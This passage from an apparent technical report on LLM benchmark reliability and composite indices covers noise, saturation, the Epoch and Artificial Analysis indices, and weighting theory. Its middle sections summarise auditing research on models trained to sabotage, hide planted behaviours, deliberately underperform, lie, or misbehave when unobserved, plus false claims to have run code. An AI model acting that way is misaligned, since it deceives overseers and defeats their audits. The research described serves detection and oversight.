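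A ratio also applies only to models similar to those it was measured on. Ai2 notes that tasks such as ARC Easy are most useful for small models, while tasks such as HumanEval and MATH 500 are most useful for large ones.

### Sources of noise

Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so checkpoint noise leaves out the luck of which questions the evaluator happened to choose. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this luck from the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question:

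total variance = variance between questions + average variance of answers to the same question

Suppose model A answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 52. If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, repeating the test will produce the same scores. But another 100 questions of the same kind could still easily reverse the models' order, because each score has a standard deviation of about 5 points from one set of questions to another.

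An evaluator can reduce the noise by giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. This removes much of the luck of drawing easy or hard questions. The evaluator can also average several answers to each question. Sida Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 problems.

| Comparison of two models | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
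|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, several answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, several answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging helps because language models usually choose their words partly at random, a step called decoding, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An evaluator has to measure this decoding noise before attributing a change in score to anything else. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports a test of whether reversing the order of the answer options changes a model's choice, with identical prompts run twice to measure how often the choice changes anyway. In six of ten models, reversing the options changed significantly more answers than repeating the prompt did. The other four were also sensitive to order, but decoding noise hid the effect until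 the randomness was removed.

The effect of prompt wording is easier to miss, because an evaluator who always uses one prompt will get stable results. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) compares decoding methods for models that generate text by filling in masked words. On two mathematics benchmarks, the methods' accuracy and ranking both changed with the prompt template.

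Training also adds noise, because two models trained the same way will score differently if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models to measure this noise. Benchmarks with more of it also had more checkpoint noise (R² = 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order), so they use checkpoint noise as a substitute that takes less compute to measure.

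When another model grades the answers, the grades can vary too. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic in which one model holds test conversations with a target model and another judges them. They had several judges score the same 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Because a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake, they also compared judges with human labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Scores also depend on which model conducts the conversation. For one artificially induced trait, the scores of the altered and normal models differed by 1 point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 led the conversations, compared with about 6 points when other models did.

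### Standard errors for clustered items

The usual standard error assumes that the questions are independent. A test of unsupported claims might instead ask ten questions about each of 100 documents, and a model that misreads a document may get all ten wrong. Sida Wang credits Miller (2024) with an important correction for such clusters. The ordinary calculation squares each question's deviation from the average score, while the clustered one adds up the deviations within each document before squaring:

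clustered standard error = √[sum over documents of (total deviation within the document)²] / number of questions

If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole document, the deviations within it add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. With *m* questions per document and a correlation of *ρ* between results on the same document, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

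For a model that answers 70% of the 1,000 questions correctly, the ordinary standard error is 1.4 points. If *ρ* is 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 5.5, which raises the standard error to 3.4 points. The 1,000 questions then provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. To compare two models, the evaluator can apply the same calculation to the differences between their answers.

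### Responsiveness to a known change

A test that gives every model 50 points has no noise, but it is useless because it doesn't respond to differences between models. To measure responsiveness, the evaluator needs two versions of a model that differ in a known way.

The easiest way to test responsiveness is to give a model opposite instructions and compare its scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports doing this with a multiple-choice test of misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to choose what a misaligned AI would. This shows that the model could recognise the misaligned answers, but not that the test would catch a model that prefers them and hides it. The paper also reports that misalignment scores rose substantially in models trained on narrow examples of harmful behaviour,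 which is closer to what an evaluator needs to know.

Gupta and colleagues used instructions to give models ten unusual behaviours, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no real difference to detect.

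Training a behaviour into a model is more realistic, but it can also change the model in other ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a finding that even harmless fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. The study therefore compares a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, instead of with the original model. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports that existing models with planted behaviours are less coherent and worse at following instructions than the models they came from. Without a suitable control, an evaluator may mistake a metric that detects damage from training for one that detects dishonesty.

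### Detection and false-alarm rates

Models with planted behaviours also let an evaluator measure how often a test catches the behaviour (the detection rate) and how often it flags a model that lacks the behaviour (the false-alarm rate).

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. A researcher who did not know which was which had two hours to classify them using the results of an automated auditing agent, and classified all five correctly. The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured it. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

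Two harmless models are far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to hide planted behaviours. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess it. An auditing agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which has a second model write many texts for the audited model to continue.

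Results varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the overall results appear to include those 12. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tests whether auditors can identify models that deliberately underperform, uses a stricter rule. To win outright, the auditors must assign at least a 90% probability of deliberate underperformance to every model that does it and no more than 50% to any harmless one.

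Tests of lie detectors must also establish what the model believes, as MASK does. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of trained models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers.

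Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.5. Three detectors that use a model's internal activations or the probabilities of its answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only told to lie, but their scores dropped to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A judge that could read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which that reasoning revealed the model's belief, so the comparison favours the judge.

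They also re-examined an earlier detector that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected an error in how the published code set the threshold, the detector caught 73.2%. If 100 out of 10,000 responses were deceptive, the detector would catch about 73 of them and wrongly flag 99 honest ones at these rates.

Ordinary questioning may also fail to distinguish a model with a hidden behaviour from one without it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five control models and five models that misbehave only when told that nobody will review their answers. They tried ten ways of provoking the misbehaviour without that trigger, and the two groups misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

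The researchers then trained a small fraction of each model's parameters on open examples of the behaviour, and models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. Training 5% of the parameters brought this behaviour to 64% of the level reached by full training, while two behaviours not known to exist in the model stayed at 0%. The method requires an evaluator to guess the behaviour but not its trigger. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

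### Saturation

A responsive metric can become unresponsive as models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest level any model has reached in practice. If the scores don't separate the top models but those models are not near that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, and its scores may separate models again as they improve.

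Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty of that gap. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are these scores as fractions and *n* is the number of test items, then

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

saturation index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and anything above that very high. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

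That count depends heavily on the formula's use of √*n* in place of the standard *n*, which Akhtar and colleagues chose to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. For a benchmark with 900 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the published formula gives a standard error of 8.4 points and an index of 0.80, which counts as high. With *n*, the standard error is 1.5 points and the index is about 0.001, which counts as very low. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this change, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks remained in the same category out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

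The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stalled progress. A benchmark on which the top five models all score 30% would have an index of 1.

Benchmark age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula depends on the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Public and private benchmarks did not differ clearly, but the sample had only eight private ones. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if the benchmark is valid and models have mastered the task.

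### Reliable scores from a leaked benchmark

A benchmark can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose ten models are equally good at coding, but five of them trained on a benchmark's leaked answers and now score 85, while the others score 60. If the noise is 1 point, the raw spread is 25 times the noise, and the same five models will score higher on every run. They will also score higher on held-out items from the leaked benchmark, because they trained on those items too. New models may show the same split if some of their developers used the leaked data. The score can also respond to real improvement, since a better coding model that never saw the answers will solve more of the problems.

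Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. OpenAI reported that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code repositories in training, according to Akhtar and colleagues. Many of the tasks that models often failed also had tests that rejected correct solutions.

A poor scoring rule can produce reliable but misleading results without any leak. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang, Han and colleagues examined, asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a score of

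F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so this program would score 0.690 and beat five of 21 real models. It would also have no decoding noise, because it would give the same answers every time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out more generally that the variance many safety benchmarks report reflects only their internal instability.

Evidence that a benchmark is valid has to come from outside the benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues compared scores on AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with results on a separate set of forbidden requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 from resampling developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports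 using AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but not as a general safety score.

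## Combining metrics into a single index

Once an evaluator's honesty tests have passed both checks, the evaluator still has to combine each model's scores into a single score to publish. That score depends on how the evaluator rescales and weights the individual scores and handles missing ones.

### The case for one number

An average of several test scores is usually less noisy than the individual scores, but correlated noise limits the gain. If the noise on each of ten tests has a standard deviation of 4 points, their average has a standard deviation of 1.3 points if the noise is independent and 2.4 points if the noise in any two tests has a correlation of 0.3. Some correlation is likely when, for example, the same model grades every test.

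An index also covers more of the construct than one test can, and it can outlast the tests in it. Benchmarks often saturate within years or even months, but an evaluator can link an old benchmark to a new one as long as some models have taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this principle to build what is now the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. The paper compared its capability estimates with an outside measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Six of those benchmarks did better than the index, but each had at most 13 models to compare.

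### Putting scores on a common scale

Metrics come in different units, and for some, lower is better. Even when two tests run from 0 to 100, the one on which models differ more has more influence on how a plain average ranks them. Evaluators often correct this with min–max normalisation, which rescales each test so that the worst model scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the following example, normalisation changes the leader from model A to model B.

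| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Raw average | Min–max average | Min–max average after model D enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 40 | 62 | 51 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last column adds a poor model, D, with scores of 40 and 0. Its zero stretches the range on test 2, so the rescaled gap between A and B on that test almost disappears and A takes the lead again, even though neither A's nor B's scores have changed. Standardising by the mean and standard deviation of the current models' scores has the same weakness. A range fixed in advance avoids it, but whoever sets the range also decides how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another.

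### Missing scores

Few models have been evaluated on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Averaging the available scores would favour models that were evaluated on easy benchmarks.

The evaluator can instead estimate the missing scores from those of similar models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests MatrixFormer, which fills in a partly empty table without further training, on benchmark scores. Such estimates can be unreliable when few reference models have a score on a task. In one trial, only two reference models had a score on a particular task, and one new model scored 15 standard deviations above their mean. The error of kernel ridge regression, a standard method, rose to 1.41 in that trial, while MatrixFormer's was 0.72.

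Scores may also be missing because developers left out their worst results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the group reduces this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores.

### Where the weights come from

Even **equal weights** involve a choice, because they depend on what the evaluator counts as one metric. In a plain average of the ten honesty tests listed earlier, the three tests for giving way to users' mistaken beliefs get 30% of the weight, and the two for false statements under pressure get 20%. Averaging within each of the four types of failure first, then across them, would give each type 25%. The Energy Transition Index of the World Economic Forum (2026), which ranks countries, uses nested averages like this for its 44 indicators, so an indicator has less influence if it shares its group with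 many others.

**Expert weights** reflect an expert's judgement of what matters. They can give a large weight to a rare but serious kind of dishonesty even if it hardly correlates with the other metrics. But another expert might choose different weights, and the data can't settle the disagreement.

**Weights fitted to an outcome** replace that judgement with a prediction problem. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, learn a weight for every question in a set of benchmarks. A model's score *s* is the weighted sum of its results, and for each pair in which model *i* ranks above model *j* on the outcome, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

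log(1 + e^(−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)))

This penalty is large when the index puts the pair in the wrong order. With weights learned from smaller models, the index correctly ordered 78% of pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters by helpfulness, compared with 54% for equal weights and 68% for the best single task. With a different measure of helpfulness, the index with learned weights ordered only 62% of pairs correctly, the same as the best single task.

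These outcomes came from reward models, which are trained to predict preferences, rather than from the judgements of people who had used the models. The reward models scored answers to a set of instruction-following prompts. The method also needs data from around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Gutierrez and colleagues found that 20 models could be enough, but only if an oracle picked the right ones. An evaluator with a few dozen trusted measurements of honesty could not fit weights this way with much confidence.

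**Principal components analysis** doesn't require an outcome measure. It finds the weighted sum of the metrics that varies most between models, which is a sensible summary if one underlying ability drives most of the scores. But the weights depend on how the metrics correlate, not on how important they are. Suppose two of three standardised tests correlate at 0.9 and the third is uncorrelated with both. The first component gives the two similar tests equal weight and the third none. If most of the tests in an honesty index mainly measure factual knowledge, this method will produce an index of factual knowledge.

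**Item response models** come from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. They estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The ability estimates account for question difficulty, so students can be compared even if they answered different questions. In the common two-parameter version, each question also has a slope, which is how sharply it separates students whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above it.

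### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues apply this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. If *C* is a model's capability, *D* a benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope, then

expected score = sigmoid(*α*(*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The 2025 version fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

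Because the index works with whole benchmarks, it can use published averages when nobody has released the answers to individual questions. But it is also sensitive to arbitrary choices about how questions are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the index's current form, a Bayesian version of the same equation. This version produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval. On the current scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive,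 so a model's score can change even if no one retests it.

Two benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. The equation gives these expected scores:

| Rise in capability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 150 | 48% to 72% | 49% to 59% |
| 160 to 165 | about 95% to 98% | about 76% to 83% |

The same five-point gain in capability adds 24 percentage points to an ARC-AGI score near the middle of the range and about 3 to one near the top. For a score *p*, the expected increase per unit of capability is

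*α* × *p*(1 − *p*)

In the Epoch index, the rate at which a benchmark score rises with capability is 0.25*α* at a score of 50% and about 0.05*α* at 95%, where *α* is the benchmark's slope parameter. A plain average would count a rise from 95% to 98% the same as a rise from 50% to 53%, but the Epoch index treats it as evidence of a much larger improvement in capability.

That evidence is also weaker, because near the ceiling a small error in the score produces a large error in the capability estimate. Epoch AI assumes that noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, in proportion to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), but the curve relating capability to score flattens faster than the noise shrinks. Under these assumptions, a score of 97% on a benchmark leaves about three times as much uncertainty about a model's capability as a score of 50%. Errors in the answer key make this worse, since they can keep even a perfect model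 below 100%.

### Specialisation in the residuals

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the equation predicts. If one number described capability completely, residuals would be noise. Ho and colleagues found that the predictions were fairly good, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but some residuals had a pattern. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. In a related analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, Greg Burnham found that two principal components explained most of the variation in scores. The first resembled general capability, and he called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

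Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for some domains. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. Domain scores can show that a developer's models are relatively strong in one domain, but they can't show which domain is progressing faster, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general score.

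Residuals do not show why a model is unusually good at something. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's *τ*) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and a single principal component then explained 86% of the variation in scores. Much of the apparent specialisation may therefore come from how much each model had already been trained on similar tasks. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that lead public rankings.

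Equal practice shows how good a model could become at a task. This is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the model, but a customer who will use it unchanged needs to know how good it is already, which is what an ordinary test measures. When the test is for honesty, training every model to pass it would remove the behaviour the evaluator wanted to measure. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar increase in agreement from a reinforcement learning method that needs no training examples, which makes the approach easier to apply but does not remove this objection.

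### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The testing firm Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by judgement. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four categories worth 25% each, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (long business projects) | 15% |
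| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business software) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source projects) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a command-line terminal) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific tasks in a terminal) | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (problems with numerical, symbolic or code answers) | 10% |
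| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual questions) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (reasoning and knowledge questions) | 10% |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. A hallucination here is a wrong answer given when the model should have admitted that it did not know. Some of the evaluations in the index use private tasks, which are harder to train on directly.

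Most of the evaluations produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a scale based on head-to-head comparisons that has no maximum. Epoch AI leaves such benchmarks out because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with a fixed range:

normalised score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1

Artificial Analysis divides by 2,000 when it normalises Elo scores, so a gain of 200 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.1 to the normalised score. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so this gain adds 1.5 points to the 100-point index. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a 200-point advantage wins about 76% of comparisons. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so a developer would need a gain of 15 percentage points there to add the same 1.5 points. Cutting the hallucination rate by 30 percentage points would also add 1.5.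 If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the 200 Elo points would add 3 points to the index, with no change to the published weights.

If two evaluations have equal weight, each task in the smaller one affects the index more. CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems, so solving one more on every attempt adds 0.25 index points. HLE-Diamond has the same weight but 1,000 questions, so one more correct answer adds 0.01. If a model solves about half of the CritPt problems, chance in which 40 problems were included could give its score a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, or 0.8 index points after weighting.

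The Artificial Analysis index, unlike the Epoch index, gives a model the same credit for going from 90% to 95% on a test as for going from 50% to 55%. Artificial Analysis deals with saturation by replacing tests. Version 4.1, announced in June 2026, dropped the instruction-following test IFBench because it no longer separated the best models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0.1 followed within months, and evaluations that were not in version 4.1 make up 55% of its weight. Frequent replacement keeps the index useful for choosing between current models, but it makes models harder to compare over time, which was one reason for having an index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI instead keeps old benchmarks such as GSM8K and HellaSwag to extend the record backwards.

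### Diversity and stability

An index needs tests that differ, or it measures only one thing. But the more the tests disagree about which models are best, the more the overall ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the results. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) measures both the disagreement and this dependence, treating tests as voters and models as candidates.

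Their measure of diversity adds up each model's ranks across all tasks. If *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then for *n* tasks and *m* models

diversity = 1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

Diversity is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings are random.

To measure instability in benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt imagine replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. An algorithm then looks for the combination of these changes across tasks that most disrupts the overall ranking. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, the changes reversed the order of 54% of model pairs and moved one of the 100 models by 85 places. On GLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16,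 they reversed 11% of pairs.

Across benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and 0.77 with the largest move. These figures appear to include extreme reference benchmarks, such as one with purely random scores and one that repeats a single task, which would strengthen the correlations. The results also come from a worst-case search that could randomize up to 99% of a task's answers. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, the share of pairs reversed on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%.

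Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant because they preserve the order of models within each task. But shrinking the gaps between models' scores on a task has the same effect on the average as giving that task less weight, so the experiment shows how far a ranking can depend on weights. That should worry an evaluator who chose equal weights for convenience, though one with good reasons for a particular set of weights need not worry about every alternative.

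Using ranks instead of scores does not remove the problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting, implies that with three or more models, no method of combining rankings can handle every possible pattern of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, prevent any single task from always deciding the result, and keep the order of two models independent of a third. The common "mean win rate" fails the last condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, models 1 and 2 each win 10 of their 18 comparisons over nine tasks. When a fourth model is added, model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, although the two models' results against each other are unchanged.

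Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that real metrics do not produce every possible pattern of rankings. Suppose an evaluator can line the models up so that, on every metric, results get steadily worse in both directions from that metric's best model. Ranking each pair of models by which does better on more metrics then gives a consistent order, and adding models doesn't change the order of the existing ones as long as the pattern still holds. Metrics can therefore disagree without making the ranking unstable. Accuracy and speed, for example, could rank the models in exactly opposite orders and still fit this pattern.

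The pattern is common but far from universal. Gordienko and colleagues looked for it in results on MMLU's 57 subjects, using 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. It held for every subject in 1,426 of those combinations. In 51 subjects, they also found metrics that produced a circle. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three metrics. An evaluator can check for the pattern before publishing a ranking, but has to check again whenever a model is added.

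Stability can conflict with resistance to gaming. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median model needed 13 of the 24 tasks under a plain average and 22 under mean win rate. A plain average counts all of a large gain on one task, but a win rate stops rising once the model has beaten every rival on that task. Mean win rate was the hardest of the study's four rules to rig by training, even though adding other models can change the order it produces.

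Even a stable ranking may serve some people badly when they disagree about what they want. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this for rankings based on users' votes. It proposes choosing the top *k* models as a group, so that for any model outside the group, the share of users who prefer it to every model in the group is at most on the order of 1/*k*. In data from the public leaderboard LMArena, the standard method could fail this condition.

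### Correlations after developers see the weights

Principal component analysis, item response models and weights fitted to an outcome all use correlations in past scores to decide how much each metric should count. These methods assume that the correlations will persist once developers can see the weights. Expert weights depend less on past scores, because an expert's reasons for caring about false statements under pressure still hold after developers adapt. But the test for such statements may stop working, and the index would then give the expert's weight to a bad measurement.

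Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had already inflated their scores. They compared capability estimates from recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks that none had reported. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress at the estimated rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reporting a benchmark is only a rough sign of having optimised for it. The comparison also doesn't show what developers would do if their place in a particular index depended on its published weights.

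Under the sigmoid model, training for one benchmark can inflate a model's estimated capability, especially when the model has few scores. Suppose a model has a true capability of 150 and scores 50% on each of four benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Its developer then trains on one benchmark's format and raises that score to 80% without improving anything else. A least-squares fit that holds the difficulties and slopes fixed now estimates the model's capability at about 153. With twelve such benchmarks, the estimate would be about 151.

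In this case the evaluator can see a possible problem in the residuals, because the fit predicts 57.5% on every benchmark and the model scores 80% on one and 50% on the rest. The evaluator can investigate, although a real talent for that one task would produce the same residuals. If the developer trains on the formats of all four benchmarks and raises every score to 80%, the residuals disappear and the estimate rises to about 164, as it would if the model had really improved.

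## Choosing weights by the effort they induce

Haupt and colleagues choose weights based on how developers will respond to them, whereas an evaluator who fits weights to past data treats those later responses as a source of error. If an index gives coding three times the weight of honesty, developers who care about their rank will probably move staff and computing power towards coding, so the weights work somewhat like a pay scheme.

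### The multitask model

The idea comes from a model of employment that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. An employee does several kinds of work, and the employer can measure only some of them. Bonuses for the measured work encourage it, but they also draw time away from the rest. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better with small bonuses or a fixed salary.

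Suppose a developer can work on reducing false statements, which an honesty index measures, or misleading omissions, which it doesn't. A unit of progress on either is worth 1 to society. The developer also gains 1 from each unit of progress on omissions, because customers complain about them. If *a*₁ is the effort spent on false statements and *a*₂ the effort spent on omissions, the developer's cost is

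½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂² + ½*a*₁*a*₂

The last term means that the two kinds of work compete, perhaps for the same engineers.

| Index weight on false statements | Effort on false statements | Effort on omissions | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 1 does some good. At a weight of 2, the developer stops working on omissions, and the burden of the extra effort cancels the whole benefit.

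In a 2002 article, the economist George Baker distinguished two faults in performance measures. A measure is noisy if it varies for reasons outside the agent's control, and distorted if the actions that raise it differ from the actions that create value. Let the vector *f* list how much each activity adds to value, let *g* list how much each adds to the score, and let *θ* be the angle between them. Suppose the activities are equally hard, doing more of one doesn't make another harder, the score has no noise, and the agent gains only through the score. Then the best weight on the score achieves cos²*θ* of the surplus that rewarding value directly would achieve.

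Suppose, unlike in the table above, that the two kinds of honesty work don't compete and that customers don't reward work on omissions. Then *f* is (1, 1) and *g* is (1, 0), so the angle is 45 degrees and the share is one half. If the score were also noisy, ten thousand more questions about false statements would reduce the noise but could not raise the share above one half.

### The optimal weighting rule

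Haupt and colleagues apply this model to an evaluator who publishes a weighted sum of item scores and a developer who responds to it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | The developer's effort on each activity, such as pretraining or fine-tuning |
| *A* | How much a unit of each activity raises each item's expected score |
| *C* | How fast the cost of each activity rises with effort |
| Σ | The variances and covariances of the noise in the item scores |
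| *r* | How strongly the developer dislikes risk |
| *v* | The published weights |
| *w* | The value to society of a point on each item |

The item scores are *y* = *Aa* + noise, and the published index is *v*ᵀ*y*. The developer chooses effort to maximise its expected index score, minus the cost of effort and a penalty for risk:

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − ½r vᵀΣv

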